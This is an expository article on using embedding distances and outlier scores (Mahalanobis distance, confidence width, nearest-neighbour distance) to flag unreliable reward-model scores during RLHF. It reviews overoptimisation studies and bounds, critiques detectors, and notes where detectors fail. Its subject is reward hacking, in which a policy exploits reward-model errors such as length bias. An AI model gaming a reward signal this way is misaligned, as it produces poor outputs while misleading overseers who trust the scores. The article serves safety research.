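# Embedding distances and outlier scores as signs that a reward model is unreliable

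## Reward models, their embeddings and the problem of unreliable rewards

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how well people would like that response. Developers use these numbers to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The estimate comes from a limited set of human judgements and can be badly wrong for responses unlike those that people judged. Embedding distances and outlier scores are attempts to detect such cases with little computation. They measure how far a response lies from familiar responses in the reward model's internal representation. A large distance suggests that the reward may be unreliable.

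RLHF usually has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on examples of good answers, which produces the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. Many methods later treat this model's outputs, called SFT responses, as the familiar ones. Next, the developers collect human comparisons between responses and fit the reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that the reward model scores its responses higher. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied this method to summaries of Reddit posts and released a dataset of 64,832 human comparisons. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a purely supervised model ten times the size.

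### Preference pairs and the reward head

A reward model is trained on preference data, which consists of prompts that each have a chosen and a rejected response. In the Reddit case, a labeller read a post and picked the better of two summaries. Comparing answers is easier for people than grading them. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater may know which of two answers is safer without knowing whether one deserves a 7.3 or an 8.1.

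To get from choices to scores, most work in the field assumes the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has some true reward R, and that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Nobody observes R, so training puts the network's own score r in its place and minimises the following quantity, averaged over all the pairs:

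loss = −log [ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))) ]

A pair adds about 0.13 to the loss when the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. Most of the correction therefore goes to pairs that the network currently ranks incorrectly.

This loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt changes no probabilities, so, as Zhao stresses, a raw score has no absolute meaning. The labels are also noisy. Stiennon and colleagues found that their own researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of comparisons. A reward model trained on such labels will make some errors on ordinary responses, and no measure of unfamiliarity can detect those errors.

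The network itself is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer: a randomly initialised linear layer with a single output, the reward head. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a reward model of this kind, and Stiennon and colleagues built theirs the same way. Everything below the head turns a prompt x and a response y into a vector e(x, y), the embedding, which runs to thousands of numbers in a large model. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, write the reward as

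r(x, y) = φ · e(x, y) = φ₁e₁ + φ₂e₂ + …

where φ holds the weights of the head. The reward therefore depends on the response only through its embedding, and two responses with the same embedding get the same score whatever their merits.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the body of the network carries over what it learned from an enormous text corpus, while the head starts from random weights and learns only from the preference data. If the training embeddings hardly vary along some direction, the data only loosely determine the head's weight along it, and the score of a response that lies far out in that direction is little better than a guess.

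### Training against the score

Left to maximise r alone, reinforcement learning could carry the policy anywhere. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy, SFT model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the SFT model's. If the policy has become 20 times as likely as the SFT model to write a certain response, and β is 0.1, the penalty on that response is 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3 units of reward. In typical implementations, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward arrives once, at the end of the response, while the penalty accumulates token by token. Stiennon and colleagues included the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and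 to keep its outputs from becoming too different from those on which the reward model trained.

The penalty restrains the policy but does not correct the reward. Zhao proves that the exact optimum of this objective gives each response its probability under the SFT model multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. With β at 0.1, a response whose score is too high by 1 gets e¹⁰, or roughly 22,000, times the weight it should have. Real training stops well short of the exact optimum, but the formula shows how a small set of overestimated responses that the SFT model almost never produced can come to dominate what the policy writes.

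### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation, or reward hacking, occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising during training while true quality stalls or falls. A hacked response is one that scores highly although its true quality is poor.

Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of Reddit summarisation policies against an earlier version of their reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and asked labellers to compare the results with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, human approval fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores became anti-correlated with human preferences. The reward model's bias towards longer summaries suggests how this can happen. When labellers had improved a summary by an edit that also shortened it, human judges preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but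 the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model ranked it higher only 62.6% of the time.

Human labels cost too much to trace this curve in detail. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a gold reward model, a larger reward model whose scores count as the truth by definition. Theirs had 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised against each proxy and recorded the gold score. The gold score rose and later fell. For best-of-n sampling, which means drawing n responses and keeping the one that the proxy scores highest, they fitted the curve

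gold score = d × (a − b × d), where d = √KL

Here KL is the divergence between the resulting policy and the starting one, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. Under this formula, the policy's quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions at n = 60,000.

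More preference data raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which rises only from about 2.5 to 3.6 over that range. The plain logarithm fits almost as well for the smallest proxy, so it is clearer that growth is slow than what exact form it takes. The experiments selected or reweighted sampled responses and did not train a policy, but the result still suggests that more labels of the same kind are unlikely to remove the problem.

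Gao and colleagues expect that the gold score falls, instead of levelling off, mainly because the reward model fails on responses outside its training distribution. They again use length as an example. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may score length itself, and optimisation then produces answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. Inaccuracy alone does not explain the decline. They show that if the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, with the gold reward and the noise both normally distributed, the expected gold reward still rises with the proxy, only more slowly. If the gold reward and the noise have equal variance, it rises half as much as the proxy.

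That explanation makes distance from the training data look like a useful signal, but the explanation is inferred from the shape of the curves. Gao and colleagues tracked the KL divergence of the policy, which does not show which individual responses the reward model scores wrongly. KL also has limits as a safeguard. In their reinforcement learning runs, the KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score attainable at a given KL, although they caution that this result could be sensitive to hyperparameters. They also note that a small, targeted change to a policy can alter its behaviour substantially while adding little KL.

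### Uncertainty scores and Mahalanobis distance

An uncertainty score indicates how far to trust each reward. The training code can subtract a multiple of this score from the reward. A developer can track the average score during training and stop when it starts to climb, or use the scores to flag individual responses for a person or a stronger model to check. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing methods of estimating this uncertainty, also mentions active learning, the practice of choosing which responses to label next, and describes the theory of uncertainty in reward models as still under-explored.

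The best-known way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty is to use an ensemble. Developers train several reward models separately, for instance with different random seeds, and take the disagreement between their scores as the uncertainty. For example, three models might score one response 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, and another 1, 3 and 5. The second response has the higher average, 3 against 2. Subtracting the variance from each average gives 1.97 for the first response and 0.33 for the second, so the first now ranks higher.

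All the members of an ensemble have to sit in memory while the policy trains. Zhang and colleagues add that with a fixed memory budget, each member has to be smaller, and larger reward models tend to be better. Ensembles of small adapters on one shared network save memory but still need a separate query per member for every response. A distance in embedding space avoids nearly all of this extra memory and computation, because the network already computes the embedding when it produces the reward. The only extra step is to multiply by a matrix prepared in advance. For an embedding of 4,096 numbers, that takes about 17 million multiplications, far fewer than a pass through a model with billions of parameters. This is the main appeal for a team that has the resources for only one large reward model.

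"Far" needs a unit of measurement, and ordinary Euclidean distance is a poor one when the data spread much more in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for that. Take a reference set, the responses whose embeddings count as familiar, and compute the mean μ of those embeddings and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much they vary along each axis and how the axes vary together. The distance of a new embedding e is

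distance(e) = √[ (e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ) ]

Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, and the reference set is centred on (0, 0) with a variance of 100 along the first axis, 1 along the second, and no correlation. The points (10, 0) and (0, 10) are both at Euclidean distance 10 from the centre. The Mahalanobis distance of (10, 0) is √(100/100) = 1, so it is one standard deviation from the centre, which is typical of the set. The Mahalanobis distance of (0, 10) is √(100/1) = 10.

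The difference could matter because of errors in the reward head. Suppose its weight on the second axis is wrong by 0.3. Among reference responses, this shifts the reward by about 0.3 in either direction, an error that may go undetected in preference data with noisy labels. At (0, 10) it shifts the reward by 3, which under the Bradley-Terry model is enough to raise a preference probability from 50% to 95%. The same error on the first axis would shift the reward by 3 on quite ordinary responses, so training would most likely have corrected it.

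Researchers disagree about how far to trust an embedding distance as a sign of an unreliable reward, and there are roughly four views. Zhang and colleagues hold that distance in the last layer bounds the reward's error, and they measure it with the confidence width, a relative of Mahalanobis distance. Others object to summarising the familiar responses by a mean and a covariance, and prefer methods that assume no particular distribution. A third group would seek out unfamiliar responses to explore or label them, whereas most methods penalise them. Sceptics reply to all of these that an unfamiliar response is not necessarily scored wrongly. One dispute is whether reward training preserves the differences between responses that a distance depends on. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) claims that hacked responses reliably stand out only in a bottleneck reward model,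 which compresses its representation to keep little besides what predicts preferences. The other disputes are about which responses and which layer to measure from, whether distances between transformer embeddings are meaningful, whether there is enough data to estimate a covariance, and what would count as a fair test.

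## The view that last-layer distance bounds the reward's error

Zhang and colleagues rely on the reward head being linear. If the true reward were also a linear function of the same embedding, every error in the score would come from wrong weights in the head, and linear regression theory would limit the size of the error for each response. The limit is proportional to the confidence width, which is larger for responses less like those in the training data. Because the claim is an inequality, one can go through the proof to see where it holds.

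### Deriving the bound

Write e for the embedding of a prompt and response, φ* for the true weights and φ̂ for the weights that training produced. The true reward is φ*·e and the score is φ̂·e, so

error = (φ̂ − φ*) · e

Nobody knows φ*, but the training data limit how far φ̂ can be from it, and they limit it more tightly in some directions than in others. The following matrix records how much data there is in each direction:

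M = λI + e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ + … + eₙeₙᵀ

The vectors e₁ to eₙ are the training embeddings. The ridge λ is a small positive number added to the diagonal of M, which keeps M invertible and pulls weights that the data leave undetermined towards zero. For any unit vector v, vᵀMv equals λ plus the sum of the squared components of the training embeddings along v.

Next comes a confidence ellipsoid. For linear regression with well-behaved noise, a theorem guarantees that with probability 1 − δ the true weights satisfy

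(φ̂ − φ*)ᵀ M (φ̂ − φ*) ≤ b²

The weights that satisfy this inequality form an ellipsoid around φ̂. The ellipsoid is narrower in directions with more data, and b sets its overall size.

The final step uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which the dot product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths. Multiplying one vector by the square root of M and the other by its inverse leaves the dot product unchanged, so

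|error| ≤ √[(φ̂ − φ*)ᵀ M (φ̂ − φ*)] × √[eᵀ M⁻¹ e] ≤ b × √[eᵀ M⁻¹ e]

The last square root is the confidence width. It depends on where the training embeddings lie, not on how people labelled them. The labels enter the bound only through b, which is the same for all responses.

In the two-axis example used earlier for Mahalanobis distance, the variances are 100 and 1. If the reference set consists of 100 training embeddings and we ignore the ridge, M has 10,000 and 100 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A response at (10, 0) has a width of √(100/10,000) = 0.1, and a response at (0, 10) has a width of √(100/100) = 1. If b is 2, the first score is within 0.2 of the truth and the second is within 2. The second score may still be exactly right, because the bound only limits how large the error can be.

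### Bandit problems, where the bound comes from

The argument comes from work on bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees a noisy reward only for that option. In a linear bandit, the expected reward is a linear function of known features. In *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011), Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári construct a confidence ellipsoid of this kind around the least-squares estimate of the weights. *Cheap Bandits* (2015) states the step from ellipsoid to width as a lemma. Bandit algorithms add the width to the estimated reward as a bonus for trying unfamiliar options, whereas Zhang and colleagues use it as a reason for caution.

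The size of the ellipsoid matters for how literally to take the bound. *Residual Bootstrap Exploration for Stochastic Linear Bandit* (2022) gives a radius of this standard form:

b = R √[ d log((1 + nL²/λ)/δ) ] + √λ S

Here R is the noise level, d the number of features, n the number of observations, L the greatest length of a feature vector and S a limit on the length of the true weight vector. Suppose a reward model has 4,096 features and 100,000 observations, with R = 1, L² = λ and δ = 0.05. The first term of b alone is then about 244. A typical training response has a squared width of about d/n, or 0.04, so its width is about 0.2. The bound therefore guarantees only that the error for such a response is less than about 50 points, when a lead of 3 points already corresponds to a 95% preference. This is too loose to be useful as an absolute guarantee. The bound may still be useful for comparing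 responses, since b multiplies every width equally.

*Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to neural networks. Its algorithm learns features with a deep network but computes the width only from the last hidden layer. An earlier algorithm, NeuralUCB, needed a matrix with a row and a column for every weight in the network. The full matrix took too much computation, so the experiments ran NeuralUCB with only the diagonal. On one benchmark with 15,000 rounds, the last-layer version took 783 seconds and NeuralUCB took 19,028. The last-layer version also made better choices on all three datasets. The problems were small, with at most 54 input attributes, and the networks had two hidden layers.

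A network's features change during training, so the linear argument does not apply to them directly. Xu and colleagues close the gap with the theory of very wide networks. When each layer has a great many units, training hardly moves any single weight, and the network behaves like a linear function of its weights near their starting values. The neural tangent kernel measures the similarity of two inputs in that regime by comparing how the output at each one responds to small changes in the weights. If the kernel matrix is positive definite, no input on the list is redundant and the linearised network can fit any rewards on it. Then, at every input on the list,

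true reward = φ* · e + remainder

and the remainder reflects how far the body of the network would have to move from its starting point. Xu and colleagues show that this remainder shifts the confidence ellipsoid, so the bound has an extra term for the bias of the learned features. They recover the performance guarantee of a linear bandit when, among other conditions, the number of units per layer is at least the cube of the number of rounds. For 15,000 rounds that is over 3 trillion units. Their experiments used 2,000.

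### The Bayesian reading and the link to Mahalanobis distance

The same quantity has a second meaning, as a standard deviation. Suppose that before seeing any data, each head weight has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²/λ, and that each observed reward carries normal noise with variance σ². After the data, the weights have a normal distribution with covariance σ²M⁻¹. The variance of the reward at e is then

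variance = σ² × eᵀ M⁻¹ e

which is the squared confidence width times the noise variance. On this reading there is no factor b that grows with the number of features, but the answer is only as good as the assumed prior and noise.

A Gaussian process generalises this. It starts from a function k that gives the similarity of two embeddings, and the reward's variance at a new response falls as the response becomes more similar to the training data:

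variance = k(e, e) − k(e, data) [K + σ²I]⁻¹ k(data, e)

K contains the similarities among the training embeddings. Zhang and colleagues note that using the dot product for k gives Bayesian linear regression. A popular alternative is the radial basis function, k = exp(−distance²/2l²), where l is a length scale. With a single training response and noise variance 0.1, the variance is 0.09 at that response, 0.67 one length scale away and almost exactly 1 at three length scales. Beyond that it stays at 1, while the linear width keeps growing in proportion to the length of the embedding.

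The confidence width is also close to the Mahalanobis distance D. The two differ in what they measure from: D starts at the mean of the reference set, and the width starts at zero. They coincide when the embedding includes a constant feature that is always 1, so that e = (1, z). Take z as the varying part of the embedding, with mean μ and covariance Σ over the n training responses. Because of the constant feature, replacing z by z − μ is an invertible change of coordinates, which leaves the width unchanged. In the new coordinates the cross terms between the constant and the rest add up to zero. Without a ridge, M then splits into two blocks, n for the constant and nΣ for the rest, and

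eᵀ M⁻¹ e = 1/n + (z − μ)ᵀ (nΣ)⁻¹ (z − μ) = (1 + D²)/n

Since n is the same for every response, ranking responses by width and ranking them by Mahalanobis distance give the same order.

Zhang and colleagues write the reward head without a constant, so ranking responses by width can differ from ranking them by distance from the mean. Suppose 100 training responses have a single feature with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, so that M is about 10,100. A response at 5 is five standard deviations below the mean, yet its width is 0.05, half the width of 0.10 at the mean. With a constant feature, the widths would be 0.51 at 5 and 0.10 at the mean. The width without a constant is smaller at 5 because a line forced through zero can only be slightly wrong near zero. An embedding coordinate that takes almost the same value for every response would act as a constant, so the size of the discrepancy depends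 on the particular reward model.

### The theorem for reward models

Zhang and colleagues adapt the neural bandit result to a reward model that learns from comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. Their theorem states that with probability 1 − δ

|r*(x, y) − r̂(x, y)| ≤ b √[ e(x, y)ᵀ M⁻¹ e(x, y) ] + const

where r* is the true reward and r̂ the estimated one. M is the ridge plus the outer products of all the embeddings in the preference data, the chosen responses and the rejected ones alike.

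The theorem assumes an infinitely wide network with a positive-definite neural tangent kernel. Zhang and colleagues defend both assumptions by citing the success of research that uses the same kernel to describe the fine-tuning of language models. The constant comes from the remainder and is the same for every response, so they drop it when comparing responses.

Dropping the constant is harmless only if it is small, and they give no value for it. If it were 5 points and the first term ran from 0.5 to 2, the limit on the error would be 5.5 for the most familiar response and 7 for the least familiar, and the width would carry little information about either. The constant may also be large because of the inputs it has to cover. In the proof by Xu and colleagues, the linear form holds on a finite list of inputs, which contains every option the learner will meet. Adding inputs to the list can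 only increase the distance the network's weights must move to fit them all. A reinforcement learning policy can write almost any text, so it is hard to see where such a list would end or why the constant would stay small.

Once M⁻¹ is available, computing the width takes on the order of d² operations per response and little memory. With 4,096 numbers per embedding, M⁻¹ uses about 67 megabytes at four bytes per number, while a 7-billion-parameter reward model uses about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

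In their training method, Zhang and colleagues tune b² instead of computing b. They choose b² from 1, 5, 10 and 15, so b is between 1 and about 3.9. The theorem therefore motivates the shape of the penalty, but its bound is not guaranteed to hold there with the stated probability of 1 − δ.

### Embeddings or differences between embeddings

A more serious problem concerns M. In a bandit, the learner observes a reward for one option, which gives information about the weights along that option's feature vector. A comparison gives information about the weights only along the difference between the two responses' embeddings, because under the Bradley-Terry model the probability of a choice depends on φ · (e(chosen) − e(rejected)).

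The step of the proof that establishes the ellipsoid has Zhang and colleagues borrowing from a theorem on generalised linear bandits, where each outcome depends on a single feature vector and M sums the outer products of those vectors. They apply it to a sum with two terms for each pair, one for each response. Let p be the model's probability that people prefer the chosen response, and p* the true probability. The chosen response contributes (p − p*) × e(chosen). Because the two probabilities in a pair add up to 1, the rejected response contributes −(p − p*) × e(rejected). Together they make

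(p − p*) × (e(chosen) − e(rejected))

so the feature vector to which the borrowed theorem applies is the difference. The matrix for which the argument works is

M_diff = λI + sum over pairs of (e(chosen) − e(rejected)) (e(chosen) − e(rejected))ᵀ

The inequality would also hold for the published M if the differences covered every direction that the embeddings cover, and to a similar degree, but the assumptions don't ensure this. *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, the version of the work published at NeurIPS 2024, has the same theorem and the same M.

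For example, suppose the first coordinate of the embedding is the response's length in paragraphs, and the second is 1 if the response answers the question and 0 if it does not. The preference data consist of 100 pairs, each with one response at (1, 0) and one at (1, 1), so every response is one paragraph long. The labels show that people prefer responses that answer the question, but they give no information about length. During reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response at (3, 0), which is three paragraphs long and does not answer the question.

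With a ridge of 1, the published M has rows (201, 100) and (100, 101), which gives the new response a width of √(9 × 101/10,301), or about 0.30. M_diff has 1 and 101 on its diagonal, which gives a width of √(9/1) = 3. Collecting 10,000 pairs of the same kind reduces the first width to 0.03 and leaves the second at 3. The second is correct, because the additional pairs contain no information about length either. With the embeddings held fixed, the gradient of the training loss along the first weight is zero for every pair, so that weight keeps its random initial value, apart from any weight decay. If it started at 0.5 and the true value is −0.5, the model overestimates the new response by 2 points relative to the one-paragraph response that also fails to answer.

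M_diff also has a drawback. The widths of (3, 0) and (1, 1) grow without limit as the ridge shrinks, even though (1, 1) occurs in every training pair. Lowering the ridge from 1 to 0.01, for example, raises the width of (3, 0) to 30. The widths grow because the preference data do not determine the first weight, and therefore do not determine the absolute score of any response.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao worked through this case a year earlier in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023), using the same two training embeddings. They build the covariance from differences and subtract a reference vector from each embedding before computing its width. Subtracting the same vector from every embedding does not change which response scores highest. As a rule of thumb, they use the most common feature vector in the data as the reference. In the example,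 with (1, 0) as the reference and a ridge of 1, the widths are as follows.

| Response | M from embeddings | M from differences | M from differences, measured from (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), in the training data | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| (3, 0), new | 0.30 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

In the first two columns, the new response is only three times as wide as the familiar one, but in the last it is twenty times as wide. The gain therefore comes from measuring a difference against a covariance of differences, and changing the matrix is not enough by itself. This also suits reinforcement learning, because an error in the gap between two responses to a prompt does harm, but a reward that is too high by the same amount for all responses to that prompt does not.

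Zhu and colleagues also show how the strength of preferences enters. Their bound on the weights is, for n comparisons and up to a constant factor,

√[ (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ]

B is a limit on the length of the true weight vector, and γ is the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve at the largest reward that the assumptions allow. The slope is 0.25 at a reward of 0 and about 0.045 at a reward of 3, so the first part of the bound is more than five times larger at 3. Comparisons with an obvious winner give little information about the size of the gap. A Bayesian treatment also gives these comparisons little weight. The usual approximation to the posterior of the head's weights takes its inverse covariance from the second derivative of the loss. For the Bradley-Terry loss, that is a sum of outer products of differences, each multiplied by p(1 − p).

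Zhu and colleagues show that this kind of caution can be necessary. They construct a problem with four responses in which picking the response with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however large the number of comparisons n. Picking the response with the highest lower confidence bound gives a loss that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, with high probability. Their theory assumes that the true reward is linear in known, fixed features, and they say that the algorithm may not be directly implementable when the reward is a neural network. Zhang and colleagues cite this work as theory without experiments, but do not adopt its covariance.

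How much the choice of matrix matters in a real reward model depends on the geometry of its embeddings. Embeddings vary with the prompt, for instance with its topic or language, and the two responses in a pair share much of that variation. The published M treats all of it as evidence about the head's weights, although it largely cancels when the two responses are compared. A policy that drifts in one of these shared directions would look more familiar than it should. Zhang and colleagues don't report comparing the two matrices, so their experiments test only the published width.

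### The first experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested the width in 2024 on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues (HH), with about 170,000 examples, and on the Reddit summaries (TL;DR). They trained a gold reward model with 13 billion parameters, used it to label pairs of responses, and flipped the labels of a random 30% of the pairs. They then trained a proxy with 7 billion parameters on these labels. Its accuracy on validation data was 69% for HH and 76% for TL;DR.

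They then trained a policy against the proxy for 1,500 steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They set the KL penalty to zero to provoke the most severe overoptimisation. Every 10 steps they recorded the gold score, the proxy score and several uncertainty estimates for the policy's responses. One estimate was the confidence width. The others came from two ensembles, one of three 7-billion-parameter reward models and one of three 3-billion-parameter models. They included the smaller ensemble because its total size is closer to that of the single proxy.

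On both datasets, the width rose as the gap between the proxy and gold scores grew. The small ensemble did worse on TL;DR, where its disagreement did not rise steadily with the gap, and enlarging it to five models did not help. Zhang and colleagues think the 3-billion-parameter models were too small to capture the preferences well.

This is good evidence that the width can serve as an alarm for a whole training run, but weaker evidence that it identifies which responses have wrong scores. When overoptimisation sets in, the gap and the policy's distance from its starting point both grow during the run, so many quantities that grow with training, including the KL divergence, would follow the gap. Because the gap is the difference between the scores of two models, each with an arbitrary zero, its growth over training means more than its size at any step.

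In an appendix, they repeated the test with a Gaussian process built on the embeddings of 2,000 randomly chosen training responses. On HH it performed much like the width. On TL;DR its uncertainty rose between steps 100 and 500, although the proxy and gold scores still agreed. The width did not rise during those steps, so they chose it over the Gaussian process. The small sample may have hurt the Gaussian process's performance, since a response can look isolated when the training responses nearest to it were left out of the sample.

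A separate set of experiments tested whether using the width improves the final policy. Here the reward model learned from real human preferences, and the KL penalty was restored with a coefficient of 0.05. The simplest method, called LWUN-s, subtracts a penalty from each response's reward based on its width. The experiments compared it with ordinary PPO and with a policy trained using a penalty based on the three-model small ensemble. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, and three people voted when its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie. The evaluation covered 200 prompts for HH and 100 for TL;DR.

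| LWUN-s against | Dataset | Win | Tie | Lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | HH | 33.5% | 39.5% | 27.0% |
| PPO | TL;DR | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Small ensemble | HH | 39.5% | 29.5% | 31.0% |
| Small ensemble | TL;DR | 64% | 8% | 26% |

The samples are small. Against PPO on HH, the penalty won 67 and lost 54 of the 121 comparisons that had a winner, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than a quarter of the time. On TL;DR, the penalty won 50 to 30, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. Against the small ensemble, the HH result of 79 to 62 is also within the range of chance, but the TL;DR result is not. So the penalty helped with summaries, and its effect on dialogue is uncertain. The comparison with the ensemble doesn't isolate the effect of the uncertainty estimate, because the ensemble also supplies the reward, and its smaller models may give worse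 rewards.

Zhang and colleagues recommend AdvPO, which searches the ellipsoid for the head weights least favourable to the policy's average response relative to a set of reference answers, and trains the policy against those weights. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) places it among the successors to ensemble penalties. AdvPO beat the per-response penalty by 67% to 30% on TL;DR and by 36% to 24.5% on HH. Some of its advantage probably comes from the reference answers. It beat ordinary PPO by 75% to 18% on TL;DR, but beat a version of PPO that also used the reference answers by only 55% to 39%. AdvPO without the reference answers lost to the full version by 74% to 17%.

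### Later results

Later evidence on the closest Bayesian counterpart of the width is mixed. *RewardUQ* compared four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, including a Bayesian linear head, with a Gaussian prior, on the embeddings of a frozen language model. The others were ensembles of small heads, ensembles of adapters, and repeated predictions with parts of the network randomly switched off. The tests covered three preference datasets and two families of base model, one general-purpose and the other already trained for reward modelling. No method was best in every test, and the ranking changed with the model's size, the dataset and the pretraining.

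The choice of base model mattered most, and the two methods that rely on frozen embeddings gained the most from a base model already trained for the task. This qualifies Zhang and colleagues' premise that general pretraining makes the embeddings rich enough for the head to be the main source of error. If much of the reward's error lies in the embedding, a bound on the head's weights will not account for it. The comparison used fixed pairs from the RewardBench benchmark, not responses from a policy in training, so it does not settle whether the width rises with overoptimisation.

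Work on ensembles supports the same conclusion. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) describes a study in which several reward models shared one body and differed only in the last layer. This ensemble gave limited improvement in best-of-n sampling, while an ensemble of adapters, which also alter the body, did about as well as an ensemble of complete models. Because the members of a last-layer ensemble differ only in the head's weights, their disagreement reflects the same uncertainty that the confidence width measures. However, the study did not test the width itself, and a few heads estimate that uncertainty only crudely, so the limited improvement could be due to the ensemble.

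## The view that no shape of the data should be assumed

The confidence width and Mahalanobis distance both reduce the reference set to a few summary statistics. This loses no information if the embeddings follow a normal distribution, which forms a single elliptical cloud. But preference data tend to mix coding questions, recipes, medical advice and requests that the assistant should refuse, in several styles and languages. If the embeddings fall into separate clusters, their mean can lie where there are no responses, and their covariance mostly reflects how far apart the clusters are. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing detectors of unfamiliar situations in reinforcement learning, lists the assumption of roughly elliptical data among the main limitations of Mahalanobis distance.

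### Two clusters and the gap between them

Suppose embeddings have a single coordinate and the reference set holds 1,000 pieces of code centred on −10 and 1,000 poems centred on 10. Each cluster is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The overall mean is 0, and the overall standard deviation is √(100 + 1), or about 10. The table compares the Mahalanobis distance of four new responses with their distance to the 10th closest reference response.

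| New response | Mahalanobis distance | Distance to 10th neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 10, centre of the poems | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| 13, edge of the poems | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 20, far outside | 2.0 | 7.7 |
| 0, in the gap | 0 | 7.4 |

The response in the gap is the most familiar of the four by Mahalanobis distance, although its closest reference response is almost 7 units away. By the neighbour distance, it is about as unfamiliar as the response at 20.

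Whether the small Mahalanobis distance is a mistake depends on the reward. If the true reward is linear in the embedding, as the argument for the confidence width assumes, then the head's error at 0 is the average of its errors at −10 and 10. The data determine the line most precisely midway between the clusters, so the small distance is correct. But suppose code and poems both deserve a score of 2, while the responses at 0 are incoherent mixtures of the two and deserve −3. A linear head fitted to the two clusters gives the mixtures a 2, and the data contain no labels that would reveal the error. The objection to a single mean and covariance is therefore strongest where the reward stops being linear in regions without data.

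One remedy is to fit a normal distribution to each cluster. This is possible for image classifiers because every training image has a class label. The standard method, as *ReMaD* (2026) describes it, computes a mean for each class and one covariance shared by all classes, then takes the distance to the nearest class mean. Preference data have no such labels, so someone would have to choose the clusters and their number. Even with labels, the clusters may not be normally distributed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) tested each class's embeddings for normality and rejected it at the 5% level. With large samples, such tests reject normality even when the departure is slight, so the paper's detection results are more informative.

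A single normal distribution can still detect hacked responses if they lie outside the whole cloud of reference data and not in its gaps. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* provides evidence for this by measuring Mahalanobis distance from the SFT responses in the compressed representation of a bottleneck reward model. Responses that GPT-4 identified as hacked had substantially larger distances than the trained policy's ordinary responses.

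### The nearest-neighbour distance

Sun and colleagues proposed a score that needs neither a mean nor a covariance. First, divide each reference embedding by its own length, so that all of them lie on a sphere of radius 1, and store the results. Then normalise the new embedding e in the same way, compute its Euclidean distance to every stored embedding, and sort the distances. The score is the k-th smallest:

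score(e) = ‖ e/‖e‖ − z₍ₖ₎ ‖

where z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest stored embedding. To turn the score into a yes-or-no decision, choose a threshold that accepts, say, 95% of familiar data. Setting the threshold requires no examples of unfamiliar data.

The method depends heavily on normalising the embeddings to the same length. Without this step, the detector wrongly accepted nearly all unfamiliar images on the ImageNet model, a share 61 percentage points higher than with it. Familiar images tended to have longer embeddings than unfamiliar ones, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions.

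Normalising embeddings discards their length, which affects the output of a reward model. The reward is a dot product with the embedding, so an embedding that points in a familiar direction but is three times as long gets three times the reward. Its confidence width also triples, but its normalised nearest-neighbour distance doesn't change. That distance would therefore fail to detect a policy that raised its reward by lengthening the embedding. The image experiments can't show whether policies do this.

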